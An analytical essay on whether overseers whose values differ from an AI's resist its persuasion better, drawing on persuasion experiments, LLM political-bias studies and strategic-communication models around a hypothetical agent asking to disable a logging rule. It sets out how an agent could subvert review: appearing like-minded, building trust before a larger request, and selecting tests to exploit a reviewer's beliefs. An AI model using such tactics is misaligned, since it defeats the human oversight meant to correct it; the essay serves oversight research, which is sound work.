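# Does an overseer whose worldview is far from an AI's resist its persuasion better?

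## What does the claim say, and what would count as a test of it?

In AI oversight, a person or another AI model checks what an AI system says or proposes before anyone acts on it. The check fails if the AI system can persuade the checker to make a bad decision. One proposed protection is to pick checkers whose beliefs and values are far from the AI's.

Suppose a software company runs an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. The agent requests permission to switch off a logging rule that slows its work. A human reviewer has to approve or reject the change, and the agent can send her a rationale, answer her questions and argue if she hesitates. The company must choose between two available reviewers. One works with the same AI models all day and shares most of the opinions they tend to express, while the other thinks the models are wrong about most things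 outside programming.

The single-overseer claim is that an overseer far from the AI in beliefs and values is harder to persuade than one close to it. Anyone who would pick the reviewer who disagrees with the models is relying on this claim. The panel claim is that several overseers with different outlooks are harder to persuade than several who think alike. Either claim could be true without the other. Even if distance didn't protect any individual, a mixed panel might still stop an argument that persuades a progressive economist but not a conservative engineer, provided the AI needs both votes. And if distant overseers do resist better, the safest panel would consist entirely of distant people, who might well all think alike.

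Neither claim seems to have been stated formally in the research literature. The clearest informal statement is in an online essay, *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, which uses Tolkien's novel to argue for the single-overseer claim. Its evidence comes from "AI-box" games, in which one AI safety researcher plays an AI locked in a computer and tries, over a few hours of text chat, to talk another researcher into releasing it. The player in the AI role seems to win about half the time. The essay argues that AI safety researchers make bad guards because they have thought a great deal about strange AI scenarios and are unusually willing to change their minds in response to an argument. According to the essay, people "sincerely convinced of a simple morality" would do better, and prison guards or spies might do better still.

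That support is thin. Readers of the essay objected that a prison guard who frees a prisoner faces near-certain punishment, while a player in a game risks almost nothing. The argument also mixes two reasons for holding out. Tolkien's hobbits resist the Ring, which the essay treats as a hostile AI, partly because they want little that it can offer and partly because they rarely reconsider what they believe. Only the first reason concerns distance from the AI's worldview, since a stubborn guard who shared all of the AI's values would also refuse. Informal suggestions for panels go no further than requiring several gatekeepers to agree unanimously, and they don't specify who the gatekeepers should be.

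### Persuasion, manipulation and subversion

An overseer is a person or AI model that approves, rejects or audits what an AI system says or proposes. The persuader is whoever tries to change the overseer's judgement, usually the AI system. Not all persuasion is a problem. For example, if the logging rule is useless and the agent explains why, the reviewer should agree.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over a hundred experts helped to prepare, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion uses honest and rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. Manipulation influences people without their full awareness or understanding, to achieve a goal. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line in practice.

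For oversight, the more important question is whether an AI system subverts it, meaning that the system gets an overseer to approve something they would reject if they fully understood it. The system can do this through manipulation, or through an argument that contains an honest mistake but is convincing enough for the overseer to accept. This definition is easier to test because it depends on the overseer's decision, not on the style of the message.

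The experiments that Bengio and colleagues collect show sizeable effects. In one with 76,977 participants, conversations with AI models moved opinions on policy issues by about 12 percentage points. In another, people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions moved by 17 points after talking to an AI system and by 9 after talking to another person. The experiment closest to the reviewer's situation had only 108 participants. They worked for half an hour on realistic tasks with 40,000 words of documents and money at stake, and a sabotaging AI system raised their error rate by 40 points. Bengio and colleagues also list evading oversight among the harms that manipulative AI output could cause. They are more cautious about effects outside the laboratory, where evidence is limited and mistakes have more serious consequences, as they would for a reviewer who could lose their job.

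In at least one real case, in July 2026, an AI agent being tested at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept a harmful change, and the maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) write in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* that the literature has acknowledged the threat of AI persuading its overseers but "not yet systematically studied" it, and that work on controlling untrusted AI tends to assume a reliable human overseer. They asked eight researchers how much a scheming AI, compared with an honest one, would raise the chance that a person makes a decision that weakens control of AI. The average answers were roughly 20 to 30 percentage points, but the researchers disagreed widely. These are guesses, and the disagreement is probably more informative than the averages.

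An overseer can be a person or another model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual taxonomy of human roles, in which a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop watches and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Much of the checking no longer involves a human. Using language models to evaluate or supervise other models "has become standard", according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026). Governance frameworks expect human overseers to understand a system's limits and interpret its output, but, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, they say little about whether anyone can realistically do so at each decision. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues trace human judgement from the choice of a model's training data to its final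 audit, and call the cognitive and social properties of that judgement "strikingly under-examined".

### Four kinds of distance

"Far from the AI" can mean at least four things, and one person can be far in some senses and near in others. Suppose the sceptical reviewer is Dana, a 58-year-old woman who votes Republican, goes to church in a small Ohio town and has run computer networks for twenty years.

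Position distance is how far the overseer's opinion on the point at issue is from the one the persuader argues for. Dana has complained about that logging rule since the company introduced it, so she and the agent already agree on the request in front of her.

Value distance is how much the overseer's goals and moral priorities differ from the persuader's. Dana's politics are far from the opinions AI models usually express. But the agent may have no aim here beyond finishing its task quickly, and if the company pays Dana a bonus for quick releases, she is close to it on the one value relevant to the decision. Value distance is also the hardest of the four to measure, because it depends on the AI's actual goals, which nobody can identify with confidence.

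Perceived distance is how different the overseer believes the persuader's values are from their own. Dana thinks people who look down on her town built the model, so she expects it to be against her. That belief could change in an afternoon if the agent were polite and talked like her colleagues.

Group difference is a difference in party, age, religion, country or something similar, used as a stand-in for value distance. A company can see these differences on a form, and Dana counts as far on almost all of them.

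Dana is a distant overseer by group and by perception, but not by position. On the value that matters for this request, she may be closer to the agent than her colleague who likes the models is. If position distance is what protects people, the company should send this request to someone who likes the logging rule, whatever that person's politics.

### Who is near to today's models, and who is far

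Most measurements put language models left of centre by American standards. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined which arguments eight models included, put first and developed at length in open-ended answers. By all three measures, every model fell in the libertarian-left quadrant, meaning left on economics and liberal on social questions. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-played conversations on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), and seven landed between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, averaged slightly to the right, but its answers varied so much that the difference from zero was not statistically significant.

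The size of the political lean depends heavily on how one asks. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports on a *Washington Post* test from June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning side in 80% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, gave only the left-leaning side in half its answers.

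In a harsher test in October, the research group Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 to name one candidate to vote for in each of 479 American elections, three times per election, and told them not to hedge. According to *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, among the answers that named a major-party candidate, GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat about 97% of the time and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican about 92% of the time. Each model also refused more than 300 times. When the researchers switched off web search and listed the candidates, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. A company that wanted an overseer whose worldview is far from the model's would therefore need to know which model is being overseen, and probably its settings.

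A test would also need to specify the overseer's country. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on about 148,000 texts that six models wrote about 107 issues in Swedish politics. Five of the models were mostly near the middle of the Swedish parties, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. So a Swedish centrist may be politically close to models that an American moderate finds rather left-wing.

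Culture gets less attention than party politics. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that closed models, which only their makers can run, score markedly higher on cultural progressivism than models anyone can download. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) identifies the large share of Western text in the training data as a likely cause of the general lean. If that is right, a religious conservative outside the West should be further from most models than almost any American voter is, though showing this would take separate measurements.

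Averages can mislead here too. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* compared 31 models with legislators, judges and a national sample of US voters. It found that the models leaned only slightly overall because their extreme views on particular topics cancelled out. A reviewer who is close to a model on average may be very far from it on guns and indistinguishable from it on trade.

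Perceived distance is a separate matter. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) draws on 180,126 judgements by 10,007 Americans of unlabelled answers from 24 models. Democrats and Republicans both saw nearly all the models as biased towards Democratic views, OpenAI's most and Google's least. According to Stanford GSB, the business school of one of the researchers, users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. According to the study's own page, *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, people may perceive plain factual information as slanted, which is a reason to distinguish perceived distance from value distance.

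Distance is a difficult basis for choosing overseers because it can change with what an overseer tells the AI about themselves. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models standard political questionnaires and varied only who the asker claimed to be. With no identity given, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70 to 77% of the most partisan questions. When the asker said "As a conservative Republican", that share fell to between 14 and 43%, and the models that had leaned furthest left shifted the most to the right. A progressive asker changed little, perhaps because the models already treated the default asker as someone who wanted a Democratic answer. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time.

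In ordinary use, the effect looks much smaller. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions with the memory of past conversations on and off. With memory on, answers shifted towards the user's party by a tenth of a standard deviation. Nobody stated their politics in the question, which may explain much of why the effect was smaller.

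Dana is far from most models on a default questionnaire, but noticeably less far once she has mentioned how she votes. Her liberal colleague starts near and stays there. An agent can change the opinions it displays on gun control to suit the listener and still have the same aim of getting the logging rule switched off. Political leanings are the best-measured part of the distance between people and AI models, but they may be almost irrelevant to a request about logging.

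### What a good test needs

A test of the claim has to vary the distance between the overseer's worldview and the AI's at random. A company that compares its AI sceptics with its AI enthusiasts is also comparing their ages, their jobs and how many hours they have spent reading AI output. Experimenters can't randomly assign values to people, but they can give the AI different goals or professed values and randomly assign overseers to the versions. Perceived distance is easier to vary, since a sentence before the conversation may be enough. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, did this by telling some participants that the model was biased against their party, but such experiments are rare.

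A test must also let the persuader adapt, as the agent in the example can by asking Dana what worries her and answering that. A fixed text written for the average reader will tend to fail on unusual readers because it wasn't written for them, so an experiment that uses one will make distance look more protective than it is.

A company needs overseers with discernment, the ability to accept sound proposals and reject unsound ones, so a test should measure that. Most persuasion studies instead report a persuasion effect, the change in opinion that a message causes compared with a control group, usually in percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100. An overseer who rejects everything would score perfectly on that measure. To measure discernment, the experiment must include both sound and unsound proposals, and the experimenters must know which is which. For panels, they must also state the decision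 rule, whether one approval suffices, a majority decides or every member must agree, because the same votes can stop a bad change under one rule and let it through under another.

Levy and colleagues have drafted part of such a test. People would answer a question that has a correct answer but is too hard to settle unaided, while an AI argues for either the correct answer or a wrong one. The experimenters would record how often people go wrong and how suspicious they become. For questions of opinion, the AI would sometimes argue for the participant's starting view and sometimes against it, which would vary position distance. So far the researchers have tried the design only on language models, and the experiments with people are still to come.

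No published experiment seems to meet all of these conditions, so the evidence on both claims is mostly indirect. It comes from theory, from opinion studies in which nobody had to approve anything, and from juries and other panels that humans tried to persuade.

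## Why might disagreement protect an overseer in theory, and where does the protection fail?

A distant overseer might resist persuasion better because people discount what they hear from someone who wants something different, as a car buyer does with a dealer. Economists have worked out how far this protects a listener, using models of strategic communication in which one party has information, another makes a decision, and the informed party has a stake in that decision. The models assume that everyone reasons perfectly, so they leave out flattery, fatigue and bad logic. This makes them unrealistic as descriptions of a human reviewer, but useful for isolating the effect of disagreement.

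### A bias the overseer knows about

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of what economists call cheap talk. An adviser knows a fact that the decision-maker doesn't and sends her a message. She can't check the message, and the adviser gives up nothing by sending it.

To apply it to the logging rule, suppose the reviewer can cut any share of the company's logging, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). The agent knows what share can be cut safely, while the reviewer considers every share equally likely. She wants to cut exactly the safe share. The agent wants to cut slightly more, by an amount b, and she knows b. So b is the distance between them on the one value that matters for this request. Each one's loss grows with the square of the difference between the actual cut and the cut they want.

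If the reviewer believed exact figures, the agent would add b to the true one. She would expect that and subtract b, so the agent would add more, and no amount of exaggeration would settle the matter. Exact figures are therefore worthless. Crawford and Sobel proved that the agent can credibly report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired some incorrect statements in the proof that such solutions exist, but the theorem was right.)

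The number of possible ranges depends on b. When the truth lies on the border between two ranges, the agent must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would misreport cases near the border. The reviewer responds to each message with a cut equal to the midpoint of its range. The agent's favourite cut, which is the border plus b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. This requires each range to be 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest range has width w, then N ranges have a total width of Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Because w must be positive, the reviewer can believe N different messages only if 2N(N−1)b is below 1.

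The result must stay below 1. When b is 0.05, three messages give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so the limit is three messages. When b is 0.1, two messages give 0.4 and three give 1.2, so the limit is two. When b is 0.25, even two messages are too many, because they give exactly 1.

| Bias b | Messages she can believe | What they stand for | Her typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 0.13 |
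| 0.1 | 2 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | none | nothing | 0.29 |

At a bias of 0.25, the agent can't mislead the reviewer, because she cuts half the logging whatever it writes. She also learns nothing from it, so her errors are as large as if it had never written to her.

The closer reviewers aren't misled either. A reviewer at 0.05 knows how self-serving each message is and takes that into account when picking the best cut. Crawford and Sobel showed that the decision-maker does better the more similar the two sides' preferences are, provided they settle on the most informative set of messages available. So when the overseer knows the bias, a more distant overseer is no better protected than a nearer one, and she learns less.

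### A bias the overseer has to guess

A real reviewer doesn't know b. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) studied a decision-maker who is unsure whether her adviser shares her goals or always pushes for the same decision.

Suppose the logging rule is either needed or useless, with equal chances, and the agent's information about it is right 90% of the time. An honest agent has the reviewer's goals. A biased one wants the rule gone regardless. If they deal with each other only once, the honest agent reports what it found and the biased agent always reports that the rule is useless. A report of "needed" must then come from an honest agent, so the reviewer can trust it as far as the information goes. After a report of "useless", the probability she should give to its being true is

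(1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ),

where λ is the chance she gave beforehand to the agent's being honest and γ is the accuracy of its information, here 0.9. If she thought the agent 90% likely to be honest, she moves from 50% to 83%. If she thought it 50% likely, she moves to 63%, and at 10% she barely moves, to 52%.

All three reviewers could be facing the same biased agent. Only their perceived distance from it differs, and that alone determines how far the agent can push them. This gives a biased agent a reason to seem like-minded. It also means that a person whose values are very far from the agent's has no protection if she doesn't realise it. The flattering shift in political answers that Törnberg and Schimmel found would lower perceived distance whether or not it was intended.

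Suspicion has a downside here too, because the reviewer who ends up at 52% would also end up there with an honest agent, whose report should have taken her to 90%.

Reputation also matters, because an agent usually makes many requests. In Morris's model, advising against the change always improves the adviser's reputation, even if the advice turns out to be wrong, because a biased adviser gives that advice less often. A biased agent may therefore hold back on small requests to earn trust for a later one. An honest agent may likewise recommend keeping a rule it believes is useless, because saying otherwise would make it look biased and weaken its advice on everything else. Morris's example is a social scientist who isn't racist, has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism, and recommends it anyway so that policymakers will keep listening to her. If the honest adviser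 cares enough about future influence, the advice carries no information, even when the adviser shares all the decision-maker's goals.

Stock analysts are a close commercial parallel, since their employers often profit when clients buy. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, found that any doubt about an analyst's incentives makes full disclosure impossible. Under certain conditions, an analyst whose interests match the investor's can credibly deliver bad news but not good news. An overseer mostly reads requests for approval, and if this result carries over to oversight, those requests deserve less belief than an agent's warnings against a change.

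Not all real investors discount biased advice as the models assume. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, studied how large and small traders on the New York Stock Exchange responded to analysts' recommendations, which tend to be too favourable. Large traders, mostly institutions, showed no unusual reaction to "buy" and sold on "hold", as if they had marked every rating down a step. Small traders bought on "buy" and did nothing on "hold". The analysts had the same incentives in both cases, so only the investors who allowed for those incentives were protected.

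### Evidence the persuader selects

Besides talking to a reviewer, an AI agent can often decide which tests to run and then show the reviewer real results. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines what a persuader can achieve by choosing what to investigate, even when it must report the outcome truthfully and the listener knows exactly what it is doing.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and both the prosecutor and the judge know that rate. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Without evidence she acquits everyone, and with perfect evidence she convicts 30. The prosecutor's best plan is an investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that half the flagged defendants are guilty, which just meets her standard, so she convicts all 60. She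 acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

The judge makes no error of reasoning, but the evidence does not help her. She decides 70 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

The same arithmetic applies to a more demanding judge. A judge who needs to be 90% sure will convict only if at least nine-tenths of the flagged defendants are guilty. The prosecutor can then flag only about three innocent defendants along with the 30 guilty ones, so the judge convicts a third of all defendants.

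Another judge might keep the 50% standard but wrongly believe that only 10% of defendants are guilty. Among 100 defendants, she expects 10 to be guilty and 90 innocent. To bring her to 50%, the investigation can flag at most 10 of those 90, or one in nine, along with the 10 guilty. Since 70 defendants are actually innocent, it can flag about eight of them. She convicts those eight and the 30 who are guilty, for a total of 38.

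| Judge | Innocent people flagged | Convictions per 100 | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 30%, convicts at 50% | 3 in 7 | 60 | 70 |
| Starts at 30%, convicts at 90% | 1 in 21 | 33 | 97 |
| Starts at 10%, convicts at 50% | 1 in 9 | 38 | 92 |

This is the best theoretical case for a sceptical overseer. Both of the tougher judges still convict every guilty defendant, because the prosecutor responds to their scepticism with better evidence. The judge with the wrong belief about guilt decides far more cases correctly than the judge with the right one. But neither of the tougher judges has to be distant from the prosecutor in politics or culture. One has a stricter standard of proof and the other starts with a lower belief that the defendant is guilty, and a company could impose a strict standard on any reviewer. In a footnote, Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the limiting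 case, in which a decision-maker can commit in advance to the persuader's least favourite outcome whenever any doubt remains, so the persuader may as well reveal everything.

The benefit depends on good evidence being available. Suppose the best possible investigation wrongly flags one innocent person in ten. A flagged defendant then has an 81% chance of being guilty, so the judge who needs 90% to convict acquits all 100 defendants, including the 30 guilty ones. A strict overseer in that position rejects every proposal, good or bad.

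The protection also depends on what the persuader knows. If the prosecutor had mistaken the sceptical judge for the ordinary one and chosen the investigation accordingly, a flag would have raised her belief in guilt only from 10% to 21%, and she would have acquitted everyone. An overseer with unusual beliefs is hardest to persuade while the persuader doesn't know about them, but a record of past decisions reveals some information about those beliefs. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a new prosecutor who knows only that a court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors all used the optimal investigation, half of those convicted were guilty, so the guilt rate was 20%. If their evidence left no doubt, it was 40%. The record narrows the possible values of the judge's starting belief but doesn't identify it.

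The prosecutor model requires that the persuader can't distort or conceal results once it has chosen the investigation. In American courts, the rule that prosecutors must disclose evidence favourable to the accused partly enforces this. An AI agent that picks its own software tests is in a similar position to the prosecutor if the reviewer can see which tests it ran and all their results. If the agent can write what it likes, its reports are cheap talk again. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other way of communicating gives the persuader a larger gain, so their figures are an upper limit on that gain when the listener is perfectly rational, though the persuader could gain more from a tired listener.

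Their model also gives a mixed answer on value distance. A persuader has reason to show more to a listener with similar preferences, because she is more likely to react to facts the way the persuader hopes, but also reason to show her less, because she needs less evidence to be swayed. In one example, a lobbyist funds studies to influence a politician and wants a policy that depends partly on the facts and partly on a fixed goal. The lobbyist reveals everything if the facts carry more than half the weight and funds no study if they carry less, however extreme the fixed goal is. A constant bias destroys communication in cheap talk, but here the politician can check the results, so she can learn everything from a lobbyist with very extreme aims if those aims respond enough to the facts.

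### Disagreement about the facts

Two people with the same goals may still expect different things. Alonso and Câmara (2016) show in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* that such a difference can itself make persuasion possible, even though an overseer who doesn't share the AI's beliefs about the world would seem harder to persuade.

In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put as much effort as possible into a project, which may be worth 1, 1.5 or 2 to the bureaucrat's agency. The bureaucrat works in proportion to the value he expects. He is optimistic and gives these values chances of 10%, 40% and 50%, for an average of 1.7. The politician gives them chances of 85%, 10% and 5%, for an average of 1.1. Each knows the other's estimates.

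If they had the same beliefs, no study could raise the effort she expects from him, because good and bad results would cancel out on average. Given their actual beliefs, a study that revealed the project's value would lower the effort she expects, since she thinks the result would disappoint him. But she can commission a study that tests only whether the value is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, he knows the value is 1 or 2, thinks 2 is five times as likely, and raises his effort to 1.83. She puts the chance of that result at 90%, so she expects an average effort of 1.8, higher than the 1.7 she would get without a study.

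The study is accurate, and the bureaucrat interprets it correctly given his own beliefs. Yet if the politician is right about the project, ruling out 1.5 leaves it worth about 1.06 on average, and the bureaucrat has just decided to work harder on it. If the bureaucrat is right, his average effort stays at 1.7 and the politician gains nothing. An agent could use a similar tactic on a reviewer who expects a lot from removing the logging rule. It could run a test that rules out a modest speed-up, knowing that the reviewer will take this as a sign of a large one, while the agent expects no speed-up.

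The example fits a general result. Alonso and Câmara prove that when there are at least three possible states of the world and the listener acts on an expected value, some study helps the persuader for almost every pair of differing beliefs. This holds even when the persuader wants the listener to do as badly as possible. They find an exception when there are only two possible states, which is rare for real proposals, and preferences are strongly opposed. In that case, any evidence that moves the listener moves her in the direction the persuader dislikes.

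The theorem's protection for the persuader is limited too. The politician gains only as judged by her own beliefs, and she has to know the bureaucrat's beliefs to design the study. A listener more pessimistic than the persuader may also do well. If the bureaucrat had been the pessimist, the politician could have gained by revealing the whole truth, though that often wouldn't have been her best option.

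### Whom does a persuader have reason to manipulate?

An overseer who already agrees doesn't need to be persuaded, as the prosecutor example shows. Suppose again that the prosecutor and judge share a starting belief about guilt, and that the judge convicts when guilt seems at least 50% likely. If they start at 10%, the prosecutor's best investigation raises the conviction rate from zero to 20%. At 30% it raises the rate to 60%, and at 49% to 98%. At 50% or above, the judge convicts everyone without any evidence, so the prosecutor gains nothing by investigating.

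An AI gains most from trying to persuade an overseer who almost agrees with it. It gains less if she is far from agreeing and convincing her would take strong evidence, and nothing if she would approve anyway. If the AI could manipulate anyone equally easily, it would have the same reason to target everyone who would otherwise refuse, but still no reason to target those who would approve.

This makes manipulation a misleading measure of how safe an overseer is. Suppose a judge wrongly believes that 60% of defendants are guilty. She convicts all 100, including the 70 innocent ones, without any prosecutor deceiving her. Similarly, a reviewer who assumes that logging is mostly clutter might approve the agent's request in ten seconds. If she would have rejected it had she fully understood the risk, she was already mistaken before the agent tried to persuade her. If she fully understands the risk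 but shares the agent's indifference to it, she approves the request without being deceived, and the company still loses its logs.

Even if distant overseers attracted more manipulation, they wouldn't necessarily be the weaker choice, because they might be the only ones the agent needed to manipulate. A fair comparison would count bad approvals from both kinds of overseer, including those given without persuasion.

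The motive to persuade can also be useful. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) model an adviser who shares the decision-maker's goals but has a different opinion about the facts. The adviser must work to find evidence, which he can hide but can't falsify. Disagreement makes him work harder, because he expects the evidence to persuade the decision-maker. He also wants to avoid coming back with nothing, since she would then suspect him of hiding unwelcome findings and move further from his opinion.

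The drawback of an adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker is that he hides unwelcome findings, which a like-minded adviser has no reason to do. If the amount of evidence were fixed, she would be at least as well off with someone who agreed with her. But when the amount of evidence depends on the adviser's effort, Che and Kartik find that she should choose one with at least a slight difference of opinion, because a small disagreement gives him a noticeable incentive to investigate and only a negligible incentive to conceal. They also find that she has to make the decision herself, because an adviser who could decide would have nobody to convince.

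Their result applies much better to differences of opinion than to differences of values. An adviser who shares the decision-maker's expectations about the facts but wants something different doesn't expect the evidence, on average, to move her towards the decision he prefers. He investigates less eagerly and is still tempted to conceal what he finds, so even a small difference in preferences may leave her worse off. For the software company, this favours a reviewer who wants what the agent is supposed to want but doubts that removing the rule will achieve it. Her doubts would give the agent a reason to test the change properly, as long as it can't forge the results or quietly approve its own request.

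## Are people harder to move when an argument starts far from their own view?

Economists often model listeners as perfect reasoners. In the 1950s, psychologists began testing ordinary listeners, often by varying how far a message was from the listener's own view. Their experiments suggested that persuaders lose listeners by asking them to change their views too much. Much larger experiments in the 2010s found that an argument tends to move supporters and opponents of a policy in the same direction, often by similar amounts. These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to.

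### The range of views a person will consider

Sherif and Hovland (1961), in *Social judgment*, treated an opinion as a set of ranges instead of a single point. The latitude of acceptance covers the positions a person finds tolerable, the latitude of rejection those they object to, and the latitude of noncommitment those they have no strong opinion about. A reviewer who wants to keep 80% of a system's logs might tolerate anything above 65%, have no strong opinion between 50% and 65%, and object to anything lower.

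If a message falls inside or close to the range of positions a person accepts, she should hear it as nearer to her own view than it is and move towards it. Sherif, Taub and Hovland, in *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, give the example of someone who expects peaceful atomic power in five years, hears that experts think it will take at least ten, and raises the estimate to six or seven. If the message falls deep in the range she rejects, it should seem more extreme than it is and move her little. It may even push her the other way, which McGraw Hill's *Theory Abstracts*, a set of textbook summaries, calls a "boomerang effect". So as the distance between the message's position and her own grows, opinion change should rise and then fall. The fall should come sooner for people who care a lot about the issue, because they reject a wider range of positions.

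Hovland, Harvey and Sherif (1957) tested this in Oklahoma, then the only American state with a complete ban on making and selling spirits (Jackman and Sherif, *Group processes and communication on the Prohibition Issue*). They recruited committed supporters and opponents of prohibition, along with students whose views were less settled, and had them listen to talks about it. Listeners changed their minds most when a talk was moderately far from their own position, and little when it was very near or very far.

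The drys came largely from temperance groups and strict religious colleges. The people whose views were furthest from a talk in favour of alcohol were therefore also the most committed to opposing it, so the experiment can't separate the effects of distance and commitment.

### Experts can ask for more

In 1960 Philip Zimbardo led students to believe that a close friend disagreed with them. The students changed their opinions most when the friend's supposed opinion was furthest from their own, whereas some other early experiments found that persuasion fell at greater distances.

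In *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*, Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963) tried to explain the difference by the discomfort of disagreeing with a credible source. A reader can't argue with an essay's writer, so they can relieve the discomfort only by changing their own mind or by deciding that the writer isn't worth listening to. The more extreme the essay, the more tempting it is to dismiss the writer, unless the writer is highly credible.

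The participants ranked stanzas of modern poetry and then read an essay that rated one of their least favourite stanzas more highly than they had. Some believed that the poet T. S. Eliot had written the essay, and others believed that a student at a teachers' college had. As the gap between the essay's rating and the participants' own grew, opinion change rose and then fell for those who believed the student wrote it, while for those who believed Eliot did, it rose and then levelled off, with no significant fall.

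Bochner and Insko (1966) suspected that even a great authority would become less persuasive if the position were extreme enough, and that earlier experiments hadn't tested positions that extreme. They chose a question with a natural scale and an obvious starting point, the number of hours of sleep a person needs each night. Participants read an essay that recommended between zero and eight hours, attributed to either a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist or the director of a YMCA. According to textbook accounts, the director's essay was most persuasive when it recommended three hours, and the physiologist's when it recommended one. For someone who began at eight hours, those recommendations were five and seven hours away.

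The curve can bend this way even if people become more sceptical with every extra hour. The change in someone's estimate is the distance to the recommendation multiplied by the share of that distance they move. A reader who moves 30% of the way towards a claim two hours from her own estimate changes it by 36 minutes. If she moves 20% of the way towards a claim five hours away, she changes it by an hour, although she trusted the writer less. If she moves 5% of the way towards a claim eight hours away, she changes it by 24 minutes. These percentages are invented, but they show why a persuader can gain by making a claim that the reader finds less believable.

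The evidence for the expert's turning point is weak. Nemecek's (1985) master's thesis reviewing these experiments, *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change*, reports that the expert's results fitted a straight line, with no significant curve. Attitude change dropped sharply at zero hours, but the drop was apparently not statistically significant. The experiment is fairly good evidence that people discount extreme claims from an ordinary source, but it leaves open whether a claim can be too extreme even when it comes from a real authority.

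An AI system that an overseer regards as an expert would be in the physiologist's position. A reviewer might dismiss a colleague's proposal to delete nearly all the logs, but seriously consider the same proposal from a system that has just found twenty bugs she missed, even though it is equally far from her own view in both cases. If credibility moves the turning point, an overseer's distance from the system's position protects her less the more she respects the system's competence.

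Nemecek worried that surprise could explain the whole pattern, because a claim that is far from the listener's opinion is often also far from what the listener expected the speaker to say. Surprise has its own effect on persuasion. In one experiment he describes, a convicted mobster was more persuasive when he argued for giving law enforcement more power rather than less. To separate surprise from distance, Nemecek varied both the speaker and the message in an experiment with 183 students. He expected the effect of distance to disappear once he held surprise constant, but it didn't. Distance therefore seems to matter in its own right, though the earlier experiments probably didn't fully separate it from surprise.

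### Persuasion in parallel

Modern survey experiments usually give the same message to people with different initial views. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) draws on 23 of these experiments to argue that people who disagree about a policy still respond to information about it in the same direction and by about the same amount. An opinion article or video typically has an effect of about five percentage points, a third to a half of which remains ten days later.

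In one of these experiments, some participants read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax, a single income tax rate for nearly everyone, while control groups read nothing. The participants were 860 online workers and 518 policy professionals, such as lawyers, journalists and Washington staff, and they gave their opinion on a scale from 1 to 7. Among the professionals who hadn't read the article, Republicans and Democrats were about 2.5 points apart. The article moved the Republican professionals by 0.52 points and the Democratic ones by 0.29, although the Democrats' change could be due to chance. Among the online workers, it moved Republicans by 1.13 points and Democrats by 0.54, both clearly above zero.

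Coppock counts this as parallel movement, since everyone moved towards the flat tax. But the Republicans, who started closer to the article's position, moved roughly twice as far. He distinguishes a strong form of his hypothesis, in which information has exactly the same effect on everyone, from a weak form, in which it never moves two groups in opposite directions. He concedes that the strong form is easy to refute and that some of his own experiments refute it. Distance that halved an argument's effect would be useful for oversight, even if it never reversed that effect.

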